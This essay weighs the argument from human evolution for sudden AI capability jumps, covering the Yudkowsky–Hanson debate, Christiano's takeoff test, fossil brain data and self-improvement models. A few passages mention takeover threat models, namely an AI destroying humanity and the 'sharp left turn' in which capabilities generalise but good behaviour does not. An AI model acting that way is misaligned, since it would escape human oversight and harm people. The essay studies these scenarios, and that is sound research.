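# What human evolution implies about sudden jumps in AI capability

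## The human fossil record and the argument built on it

Some researchers argue from human evolution that artificial intelligence could become powerful abruptly. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and the two species are still very similar in anatomy and genes. Yet only humans went on to farm, build cities and fly to the Moon. These researchers infer that a modest change in the design of a mind can enormously increase what it can do, and that AI may go through a similar jump. Others think the human case has a different explanation, or that it doesn't apply to AI.

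The dispute goes back to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson in front of a few thousand blog readers. It matters in practice because if somewhat weaker systems transform the economy years before very powerful ones arrive, governments and developers will have time to run tests and correct mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that otherwise people will have to work out the safeguards beforehand, without trial and error.

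### From the common ancestor to industry

A hominin is a member of the human line after its split from the chimpanzee line; much of the older writing on AI uses "hominid" in the same sense. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, used DNA to date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Some anthropologists count *Sahelanthropus*, a fossil species from Chad, as the earliest hominin, but it lived about 7 million years ago, before the split as dated by DNA. Either the genetic dates are too recent or *Sahelanthropus* is not a hominin, but the argument about AI does not depend on which is true.

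Most of the figures below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023), a review of measurements of the space inside fossil skulls. The samples are often tiny, with one skull for *Sahelanthropus* and four for *Australopithecus afarensis*, compared with more than 500 for living people.

| Approximate date | Species or event | Mean brain volume |
|---|---|---|
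| 7 million years ago | *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 360–370 ml |
| 5.5–6.3 million years ago | Human and chimpanzee lines split | 405 ml in living chimpanzees |
| 3.9–3 million years ago | *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton "Lucy" | 446 ml |
| More than 2.6 million years ago | First stone tools | – |
| From 2 million years ago | *Homo erectus* | 825 ml (early African skulls); 959 ml (Asian skulls) |
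| From 600,000 years ago | *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 ml |
| From 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* | 1,499 ml in Ice Age skulls; 1,330 ml today |
| From 12,000 years ago | Farming | – |
| From 250 years ago | Industry | – |

Several entries in the table are less settled than they look. Tattersall and colleagues reserve the name *Homo erectus* for the Asian fossils and put the early African ones in a separate species, *Homo ergaster*, whereas the Natural History Museum's *Homo erectus our ancient ancestor* treats them as one species that appeared in Africa about two million years ago. Finds announced in October 2026 support the early date (IFLScience, *Oldest Ever Homo Erectus Fossils Dating To 2 Million Years Old*, 2026; Nield, *New Fossil Confirms a Human Ancestor Appeared 200,000 Years Earlier Than Expected*, 2026). Live Science's *Homo erectus* dates the origin of *Homo sapiens*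 to 300,000 years ago, but Tattersall and colleagues date it to about 230,000 years ago because they exclude the older skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco.

Not every branch of the family grew a larger brain. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin that lived in Indonesia around 100,000 years ago, had a brain of about 426 ml, only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Anthropologists also disagree about how gradual the growth was. Tattersall and colleagues describe it as episodic and tied to the arrival of new species, but Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues found in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024) that most of the growth took place within species.

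The bottom of the table is the most notable part for the argument about AI. Farming takes up roughly the last 0.2 percent of the time since the split, and industry about a fiftieth of that. Yet the brain did not grow in either period. People today have brains about a ninth smaller than those of Ice Age hunters, so additional brain volume did not produce the last and steepest part of the human rise.

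### The argument in five premises

Written out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Humans and chimpanzees are biologically close.
2. Their power over the world differs enormously.
3. So a small change in the design of a mind can yield a large change in power.
4. AI development searches a similar space of designs.
5. So AI may jump in power too.

How close the genomes in premise 1 are depends on what one counts. Yoo and colleagues found more divergence among ape genomes than earlier estimates had suggested. Between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome either failed to align with another or did not match it one to one, partly because rapidly changing, repetitive stretches of DNA are hard to align. The match is much closer when counting genes. The ape genomes contain counterparts of at least 99 percent of human genes, with slightly more than 1,000 genes gained, duplicated or lost. Biologists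 connect a few of the genes found only in humans with the evolution of the frontal cortex. The greater divergence does not undermine premise 1, which rests on how little time there was for redesign. In a written exchange about takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argues that natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them, so whatever separates a human from a chimpanzee has to fit within a small number of changes.

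Premise 2 is the least technical. In Yudkowsky's version, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the human effect on the environment, and there are no "chimpanzees with spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon".

Premise 3 is the first real inference, and even if the human case is exactly as described, it shows only that a small alteration brings a large gain in at least one place. It doesn't show how common such places are, how hard they are to find, or what the alteration was. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a catalogue of arguments by a research group that studies the future of AI, separates two versions of the argument. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.) In one, the relevant difference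 is brain size, which would imply that more computing hardware brings disproportionate gains in AI. In the other, broader version, humans are vastly more successful than their relatives although little evolutionary time separates them, so evolution must have produced a jump somewhere near the human level. AI Impacts describes this as a jump "in returns, if not in intelligence itself", since a creature only slightly cleverer than its rivals might still take nearly everything.

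Premise 4 extends the argument from biology to engineering. The "space of designs" is the range of possible brains or programs, and searching it means trying variants and keeping the ones that do better. Natural selection does this through differences in how many offspring survive. AI developers do it by training models, comparing them and changing how they build them. If one short step in that space leads from an ape's mind to an engineer's, a different search through the same space might reach a similar step. The two searches need to be alike only in whatever respect made the human jump possible, and much of the later dispute is about what that was.

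The conclusion, premise 5, is only that a jump "may" happen, which few people would deny. People in this debate disagree about whether a jump is likely, and they sometimes cite the same evidence to show that it is possible and that it is likely, without distinguishing the two claims.

### Takeoffs and discontinuities

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about where human level lies, so researchers have proposed endpoints that are easier to measure. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

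A discontinuity is a jump in some measure well above its past trend. AI Impacts measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. If a score has risen by 10 points a year and one new system raises it by 60, the jump equals six years of progress. In AI Impacts' own example, computer chess ratings jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years of progress. This method depends on a judgement about how to extend the old trend. It excludes cases in which a quantity goes from zero to something, because otherwise the first scooter of a given brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand.

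Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed a different kind of test. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicts a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. So a slow takeoff includes a period of faster world growth than anyone alive has seen, before growth becomes explosive. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because a growing economy that doubles in one year also at least doubles over any four-year interval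 containing that year.

"Slow" is a slightly misleading word, because even Christiano's version is much faster than any mainstream view, as *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that criticises his reasoning, points out. The two camps differ over what happens before transformative AI arrives. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems have already changed the world a great deal by then, whereas in a fast one they give little warning. Yudkowsky is willing to use the test if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as a year in which output doubles, since he expects the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until an AI destroys humanity. On those terms, he would bet that no four-year doubling comes first.

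Speed and discontinuity are separate properties. A second Astral Codex Ten essay, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down safely even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Davidson forecasts a similarly steep but continuous rise, with about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of jobs and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems within another year. Conversely, the chess jump of 2007 was a discontinuity but changed very little outside chess.

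*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a simple model in which takeoff can be fast on Christiano's test without any discontinuity in AI output. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year while human output stays the same. The first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output equals human output (the sum goes from 2 to 4). Over the previous four years, the total has grown by a factor of 1.98, almost exactly the factor of 2 that separates slow from fast takeoff on Christiano's test. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is half of human output, and the total has grown by only about 50 percent in the previous four years. This counts as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, but AI Impacts would find no discontinuity in AI output,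 because it has followed the same exponential curve throughout.

The human case needs the same care, because a few million years is sudden only compared with a much longer period. Astral Codex Ten makes a comparison, which it admits is forced, between animal evolution since the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, and AI research since the mid-1950s. The roughly seven million years between the common ancestor and modern humans then correspond to about one year of AI history. On that scale, even a process with many intermediate stages, such as *Homo erectus*, would end before most institutions could respond.

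### Who disputes which premise

Yudkowsky defends the whole argument, and in the 2008 debate he expected AI to go from human-like to superintelligent in between a few hours and a few years. Hanson expected a change spread over decades, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He rejects premise 3 because he thinks shared knowledge, not a better brain design, made humans powerful. Christiano disputes premise 4 because he thinks natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that AI developers deliberately pursue. He still puts the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. AI Impacts doubts both premises 3 and 4 and calls the question open.

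Two later positions differ more sharply. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts the argument and adds a conclusion, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks premise 4 fails so completely that evolution is no evidence for such a turn.

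Some objections can be raised from any side of the debate. Whether human origins look discontinuous depends on the measure, because the gap in premise 2 is about a factor of three in brain volume but too large to estimate in engineering. Premise 3 is most plausible if intelligence is one general mechanism that a small change could improve everywhere at once, and much less plausible if it is a collection of specialised tools. The human record is also subject to an observation selection effect. Evidence can be collected only where observers evolved, so the record cannot show by itself how often evolution finds a change like the one in premise 3. Finally, the step to premise 5 rests on a single case, which has to be weighed against a long history of technologies in which large discontinuities are rare, by AI Impacts' count.

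## Yudkowsky's case that returns to intelligence did not diminish

Besides the gap between humans and chimpanzees, Yudkowsky's argument relies on the claim that natural selection kept improving hominin brains for millions of years without each improvement becoming much harder to find than the last. He infers that an AI working on its own design would also keep finding improvements, and would find them faster and faster because each one would make it better at looking for the next. He sketched the argument in blog posts in 2008, most of them during the debate with Hanson, and developed it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

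### The 2008 posts

*Optimization and the Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote before the debate began, treats natural selection and human thought as two examples of optimization, a process that finds rare, effective designs among a huge number of useless ones. Genes hardly ever change how natural selection works. Sexual reproduction is the best-known exception, because it produces new combinations of genes for selection to act on. Similarly, people have invented writing and science but still think with much the same brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own program could improve the process it uses to make improvements.

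*Life's Story Continues*, from 21 November 2008, argues that such powerful improvements are rare in the history of life because natural selection can't plan ahead. A change has to help its bearers within a generation or two or it dies out, even if it would have made evolution much faster a thousand generations later. So the scarcity of these changes doesn't show that they are hard to make. In a comment reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson replied that the effect of an innovation depends on much else, including how many further innovations it makes possible. Yudkowsky's post had already allowed that progress can accelerate simply because one innovation leads to others, and he expected self-improvement to add to this effect.

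*Surprised by Brains* took up the growth of the brain soon afterwards, in an imaginary conversation set before humans had achieved very much. A Believer expects hominins with language to design complex machines thousands of times faster than natural selection can. A Skeptic answers that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing such machines, and that diminishing returns must set in somewhere. When the Believer asks why brains have been getting larger, the Skeptic attributes it to sexual selection (competition for mates), and the Believer has no answer. The Believer also cannot say why chimpanzees, with 95 percent of the same genome, won't keep up. The reason might be a critical threshold in the nature of thought, a kind of compound interest on what the young learn while growing up, or several such causes multiplying each other. In the comments, Yudkowsky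 agreed that this was a surface analogy and proved nothing. He wanted readers to notice how absurd the human future would have sounded in advance.

In *Hard Takeoff*, from 2 December, Yudkowsky writes that the difference between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, much as a machine might become far more powerful once someone fits the last gear. The suggestion is only light because several million years is long enough for a whole cascade of adaptations. He also considers the possibility that our ancestors merely became more curious and applied their existing brainpower to new things. In that case, an AI might not jump at the same point, but it would be effective at an earlier stage than human evolution implies.

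The 2013 report depends less on a threshold and centers on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more intelligence an agent gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky compares it to the number *k* in a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and an AI's attempts to improve itself would too. With *k* slightly above 1, AI would speed up the world economy at a pace people could still follow. Yudkowsky expects a value far above 1, and human evolution is one of his main reasons.

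### What the growth of the brain shows

The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 percent. If further thinking would bring little advantage, selection should favour a slightly smaller brain and leave the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Yudkowsky compares this to a person whose rooms are already bright enough and who spends less on lighting after switching to more efficient bulbs. But hominin brains grew as their algorithms improved, so the improvements must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on electricity.

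For the brain to grow in this way, more tissue had to produce better thinking, and better thinking had to produce more surviving offspring. If either return had fallen steeply, brains would have shrunk.

A small model clarifies how much this rules out. Let *b* be the size of the brain, *a* the efficiency of its algorithms and *c* the energy it uses per unit of size. Thinking power is *x* = *ab*, and selection favours the size that maximises the benefit of thinking minus the energy used, *cb*. In each of the following cases, returns to thinking power diminish, but at different rates.

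| Benefit of thinking power *x* | Best brain size | If efficiency *a* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2√*x* | *a*/*c*² | The brain doubles in size |
| ln *x* | 1/*c* | The brain stays the same size |
| A constant minus 1/*x* | 1/√(*ac*) | The brain shrinks by 29 percent |

The growth of hominin brains rules out the last two rows, at least as averages over the whole period, but not the first, in which a fourfold increase in thinking power brings only twice the benefit. So it can't show that returns were constant, let alone rising. Yudkowsky's wording mostly allows for this, since he excludes only "strongly" or "sharply" diminishing returns. In the model, brains can also grow without better algorithms, because food that is easier to get lowers *c* and so raises the best brain size in every row. Yudkowsky argues separately that algorithms did improve. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly,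 he reasons, so if scaling up an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human, it would have taken much less time.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that brain size tells us "very little quantitatively". The report gives the increase over chimpanzees as fourfold and *Hard Takeoff* gives it as fivefold in one place, while the average volumes for living chimpanzees and people differ by a factor of 3.3. We can't tell from any of these figures how much cleverer a larger brain is, because brain size and algorithms changed together. Yudkowsky argues that brain growth is evidence about rising fitness returns on size, and that people shouldn't read a scaling law for intelligence directly from it. When he announced the report, he gave this as an example of an idea that readers wouldn't have met before.

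The evidence is stronger against one objection. Some people had told Yudkowsky that machines could never far exceed humans because each step in ability would require exponentially more computing power. If that were generally true, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* should have required a brain something like a hundred times as large, even with improved algorithms, but it required one only about three times as large. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than an average scientist, yet his brain wasn't even twice the normal size. Yudkowsky also accepts that 25 percent more brain volume can't be enough for superintelligence, because some living people have brains that much larger than average. Brain size and measured IQ have a correlation of about 0.3, but he notes that childhood nutrition or disease might affect both.

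The recent past fits the argument less well. Yudkowsky concludes that selection for larger brains, as such, can't have been strong in very recent evolution. Women safely give birth to children with larger heads than average, and Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, so the birth canal seems to have left room for further growth. The average human brain has even shrunk since the Ice Age. By the reasoning that he applies to the earlier growth, this should mean that returns had begun to diminish sharply, either because extra brain tissue improved thinking less or because better thinking led to fewer additional offspring. He accepts in a footnote that returns may well have levelled off. People needn't have become less intelligent, because a more efficient brain can do the same work with less tissue.

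### The return on a single mutation

Yudkowsky's second argument is that later gains in intelligence did not take much longer to evolve than earlier ones. If intelligence had become ten times harder to improve, *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. In the fossil record, average brain volume grew by 85 percent in the one to two million years between *Australopithecus afarensis* and the early African *Homo erectus*, and by another 82 percent in the roughly two million years that followed, up to the *Homo sapiens* of the Ice Age. Yudkowsky says that tools, campfires and throat anatomy suggest a similarly steady or slightly accelerating course, though he admits that this is hand-waving.

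One could object that time is the wrong measure of evolutionary effort, because selection pressure, the degree to which a trait affects how many offspring its bearers leave, can change. Once hominins relied largely on intelligence to survive, competition among them would have depended much more on brains than on strength or armour. If this made selection for intelligence a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, the last two million years could contain as much selection on brains as the whole earlier history of animals. Further gains in intelligence would then have become much harder to achieve, even though progress over time was steady.

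Yudkowsky's reply uses two standard results from population genetics. If a new mutation gives its bearers a fitness advantage of *s*, meaning they leave on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others, the chance that it eventually spreads to the whole population is about 2*s*. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. For an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, the chance is about 6 percent and the time is 2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03, or about 875 generations. The table gives the results for smaller advantages in the same population, with 25 years to a generation.

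| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading to everyone | Generations needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1.5% | 3% | 1,750 | 44,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 |
| 0.003% | 0.006% | 875,000 | 22 million |

Halving a mutation's advantage doubles the time it needs to spread through the population and halves its chance of doing so. A mutation with a thousandth of the original advantage would need more than three times as long as the human line has existed, and 9,999 times out of 10,000 it would disappear first. If the benefits of improving the brain had fallen to almost nothing, hominin brains would have almost stopped evolving, however intense the competition. Since they kept evolving, each successful mutation must have brought a substantial advantage. Yudkowsky concludes that stronger selection would mean that many worthwhile improvements separate humans from chimpanzees,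 and so that the difference in intelligence is very large. A critic therefore can't claim both that selection was strong with steeply falling fitness returns and that the difference between the two species is small.

The same formulas limit how much new machinery could have evolved. Suppose mutation B is useful only to animals that already have mutation A, and C is useful only with both. Selection can't favour B until A is common, or C until both are. Six million years contain about 240,000 generations, so if every mutation had a 3 percent advantage and had to wait until the previous one had spread to everyone, fewer than 300 could have spread one after another. This limit is approximate, because B can begin to spread before A is universal, while many useful mutations have smaller advantages or take a long time to appear. Selection can also work on many independent mutations at once, so stronger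 competition can add many separate adjustments but does much less to lengthen a chain in which each part depends on the last. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why a human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with a bigger prefrontal cortex and no major new organs. This supports the premise that a fairly small change in design separates the two species.

But this floor applies to a mutation's fitness advantage, while an AI developer cares about how much intelligence it adds. The fitness advantage is roughly the amount of ability added multiplied by the reproductive value of each unit of ability, and that value can change. Suppose that in an early population a mutation has to add ten units of ability to bring a 3 percent advantage. Later, fiercer competition makes each unit worth ten times as much, so a mutation that adds only one unit brings the same 3 percent. Both mutations spread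 in about 875 generations, so an observer could not tell from their speed that the return in ability had fallen by nine tenths.

The Skeptic made this point about sexual selection in *Surprised by Brains*, and in 2013 Yudkowsky partly accepts it. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer, small differences in ability bring disproportionate rewards, and he says we should then lower our estimate of how much the same differences would help a machine working on a scientific problem. He still thinks it takes a "baroque interpretation" of the record to find diminishing returns. This seems too confident, because the problem isn't limited to mate choice. Any increase in selection pressure on intelligence raises the reproductive value of each unit of ability, whether the competition is for mates or food. Yudkowsky thinks such an increase almost certainly took place, and it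 would allow mutations that added less ability to spread. If the pressure grew tenfold, the record is compatible with a considerable fall in how much ability each successful mutation added.

This doesn't show that returns fell, because how much the pressure grew is unknown. Yudkowsky also has other evidence, including that no second species has come close to catching up. Conversely, a great increase in ability may bring few additional descendants, as with von Neumann, who had one child. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano goes further and argues that evolution was optimizing something quite different from human dominance of the world.

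### From evolution's difficulties to the engineer's

Yudkowsky thinks engineers are unlikely to struggle where natural selection did not, because natural selection is a very poor designer. He compares it to a world in which every 2 percent improvement to car engines since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to be adopted, with only a 4 percent chance of being adopted at all. Selection also needs every intermediate form to be useful straight away, which is why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things, although they work very well where they did evolve. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work backwards. So any given improvement should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, even though evolution started hundreds of millions of years earlier.

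He then considers a future in which engineers take 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if they then needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*, and humans and chimpanzees share the great majority of their brain structures, including the cerebellum and the areas that recognise objects. He calls human intelligence the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have, so it would be strange if engineers could build everything humans share with chimpanzees and then got stuck on the remainder.

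The example gets its force from the expectation that engineers would divide their time between the two stages in the same proportion as evolution did. If animal evolution took 500 million years, the last 1.7 million of which led from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, then 80 years of engineering for the first stage would imply a little over three months for the second. But the claim that every step is easier for engineers doesn't imply that proportion. Ninety years for the second stage is also far less than 1.7 million, so the surprising future satisfies the claim too. Yudkowsky recognizes this and also assumes that the engineers' difficulties have roughly the same shape as evolution's. He considers a different shape a "specific complex irregularity" for which nobody has any evidence, and he gives such irregularities a low probability.

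For the figures of 80 and 90 years to be right, the engineers' advantage over natural selection would have to be about 330 times greater in the first stage than in the second. That difference is large but not obviously improbable. The engineers' advantage varies greatly from task to task, as the wheel shows. Much of the first 500 million years also went into eyes, limbs, digestion and immune systems, which an AI developer can skip or buy. If most of what engineers can skip comes early, the last stage will take up a much larger share of their work than it did of evolution's.

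Yudkowsky says that if someone from the future told him the surprising outcome had happened, he would suppose that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like a *Homo erectus*, much as chess programs beat people by methods that are useless for anything else. So the inference applies most directly to engineers who build something like an animal brain and then extend it. It is weaker for systems that reach similar scores by different methods.

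### Feeding intelligence back into itself

So far the argument concerns a mind improved by an outside process. Natural selection produced *Homo erectus*, but it couldn't then use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation. An AI could use each improvement to look for the next. *Hard Takeoff* explains the difference with a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total income grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the investor buys more bonds with it, the holding grows in proportion to its size, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which makes the growth exponential. At 10 percent a year, one unit of money earns a total of 5 units over 50 years if the investor spends the interest, but grows to about 148 units with continuous reinvestment.

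Whether an AI's growth would explode depends on the returns that the fossil record is supposed to reveal. Let *X* be the total optimization put into a mind so far, and let intelligence be a function of *X*. Under steady selection from outside, *X* grows at a constant rate. When the mind improves itself, *X* grows at a rate equal to the mind's current intelligence. If both start at 1, intelligence at time *t* is as follows.

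| Intelligence produced by *X* | With steady selection from outside | With self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| √*X* (diminishing returns) | √(1 + *t*) | 1 + *t*/2 |
| *X* (constant returns) | 1 + *t* | e^*t* |
| *X*² (increasing returns) | (1 + *t*)² | 1/(1 − *t*)², infinite at *t* = 1 |

At *t* = 8, a mind with constant returns has an intelligence of 9 if something else improves it and 2,981 if it improves itself. With square-root returns, the figures are 3 and 5. Yudkowsky believes that hominin evolution had constant returns (the second row) or something between the second and third rows, and so that self-improvement would bring explosive growth. If the true returns were closer to square-root (the first row), which the evidence from brain size allows, self-improvement would still help, but growth would only be steady.

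This also bears on his prediction that an AI will either "bottleneck" or "break through". Yudkowsky thinks that a chain of improvements that feeds on itself should quickly peter out or explode, and that only an improbably exact law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. But in the table, square-root returns do neither, and every power between the square root and the straight line gives growth that continues without exploding. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* made a related objection, that *m* in the bond equation can have any value, so no threshold separates fast from slow. Yudkowsky's better defence, from the same discussion, is that most possible speeds are either much slower or much faster than those of human institutions, so it would be a coincidence if an AI's matched. But a match would be less of a coincidence if we consider that human developers set the initial pace.

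The fossil record gives no value for *m*, so expecting great speed requires a separate argument about how long each round of reinvestment takes. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output took two minutes to double because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer quick investments for a similar reason. An investment that multiplies ability by 1.001 in an hour, repeated for a year, gives a factor of about 6,300, which is far more than one that multiplies ability by 100 in a year. Rewriting code or renting computers takes much less time than building a chip factory, so an AI would start there.

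*Hard Takeoff* adds that hominin brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. More hardware also makes each later software improvement more valuable, just as a 1 percent gain in efficiency for a million dollars is an excellent purchase for a billion-dollar company but a bad one for a ten-million-dollar company.

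Yudkowsky sees no reason why returns to intelligence should start to fall just above the human level, though they could. He thinks human minds leave much room for improvement. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and programmers write code with brains that evolved largely for dealing with other people.

Yudkowsky is much less certain about when an intelligence explosion would start. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, so a designer doesn't need to be as intelligent as what it designs. But that took an estimated 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI might search more cleverly than natural selection and more widely than human programmers, and so begin to improve itself while still less intelligent than the programmers. Self-improvement might also fail altogether below some level of ability, as mice would presumably do no better than chance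 at redesigning mice. Yudkowsky's median guess in 2013 was that an explosion would require much more than an improved genetic algorithm but significantly less than a fast machine equivalent of von Neumann working on many problems at once. He based this mostly on not knowing where in that range the threshold lies.

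## Hanson's case that shared knowledge made the difference

When Yudkowsky estimates the returns to intelligence, he assumes that better brains were the main reason for the human rise. Hanson thinks the main reason was cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. The people who built the Moon rocket, for example, had learned mathematics, metalworking and chemistry from others, who had mostly learned them from others too. So the rocket is little evidence of how much cleverer one human is than one chimpanzee.

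### Many small insights

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single AI written by programmers would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's figure was above 10 percent. Drawing on economic research about innovation, Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

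Hanson's main example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to make tools that would help it make better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had an excellent start if a small group could outpace the rest of the world by improving its own means of improvement. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a visit to the future would have helped the team much, because it would still have lacked all the minor improvements. Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling, because a mouse doesn't change its user's brain.

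Hanson gave his clearest account of the chimpanzee case in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias about a second debate in 2011. Chimpanzees have some culture, he writes, but not enough. Language made human culture more precise and easier to carry around, and free hands and wider ranges gave humans more use for it. He adds that culture has a threshold effect, in which a small change in some quantity makes a large difference once the quantity passes a critical value. Below that value, culture brings only minor benefits.

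This doesn't explain why humans took nearly all the gains. Farming and industry made their pioneers rich, but peoples who adopted them later also gained a great deal. Hanson's explanation is that useful genes can hardly ever cross from one species to another. Chimpanzees couldn't copy whatever had made human culture possible the way a neighbour can copy a farmer's methods, and they had too little to offer as partners to benefit in other ways.

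Hanson thinks brains mattered too. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that language and cultural evolution seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain, which changed how much weight its existing parts received. He would reconsider if someone found a major difference in architecture between human and ape brains, or if experiments showed that a better architecture makes an AI system 10 or 100 times better rather than 10 percent better.

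Researchers in cultural evolution had reached a similar view of the human past. Over the last 60,000 years, people have spread across a wider range than any other land species. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that people could live in so many habitats only because they learned from one another, and that individual brainpower can't explain this spread.

Yudkowsky argued in 2011 that chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society, however much culture surrounds them. Hanson replied that many people can't do the most demanding jobs either, and nobody concludes that their brains lack some special component. He added that chimpanzees don't even do simple jobs that seem well within their abilities, because most animals refuse to take orders. That refusal explains why farmers don't employ chimpanzees, but not why a willing chimpanzee couldn't learn algebra.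 Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on this point, since some difference between individual chimpanzee and human brains has to account for that inability.

### A history of growth modes

Hanson's other evidence comes from economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into three growth modes, periods in which world output doubles at a roughly constant interval. For most of that time nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so he uses population to estimate output. He adds the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison, although it isn't a form of output. The table shows his preferred version of the model.

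| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 550 million years ago | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

On this measure the arrival of humans is no more dramatic than that of farming or industry, and those two happened without a new kind of brain. Hanson also points out that the population humans could support began to grow faster when they first appeared, but did not suddenly jump. He infers that each transition brought a better way of spreading innovations. Farming began when foragers had collectively learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He suggests that industry began when the economy had become large and dense enough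 to support networks of specialists. Scientific thinking had appeared many times before without much effect, but from about 1750 the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years.

The evidence for the oldest mode is thin. Hanson's series has 54 data points, of which only two are earlier than 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million people some 750,000 years ago. The smooth curve between them could hide a sudden change in the human mind. Many archaeologists used to believe that such a change, a "creative explosion", happened about 50,000 years ago. Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* treats this as a test of Hanson's model, which implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago. Hanson cites archaeological finds that favour a gradual history, such as stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, but accepts that the data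 are poor.

The most recent mode fits less well than it did when Hanson published. If industry became the larger part of the model in 2020, output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years by then. According to Open Philanthropy, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson had warned that the model was worse at dates than at growth rates. When he fitted it to data up to 1900 only, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output actually grew 37-fold. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves together, predicted 35-fold growth. But that version includes an extra mode between farming and industry, with a 58-year doubling time, that Hanson could not easily interpret.

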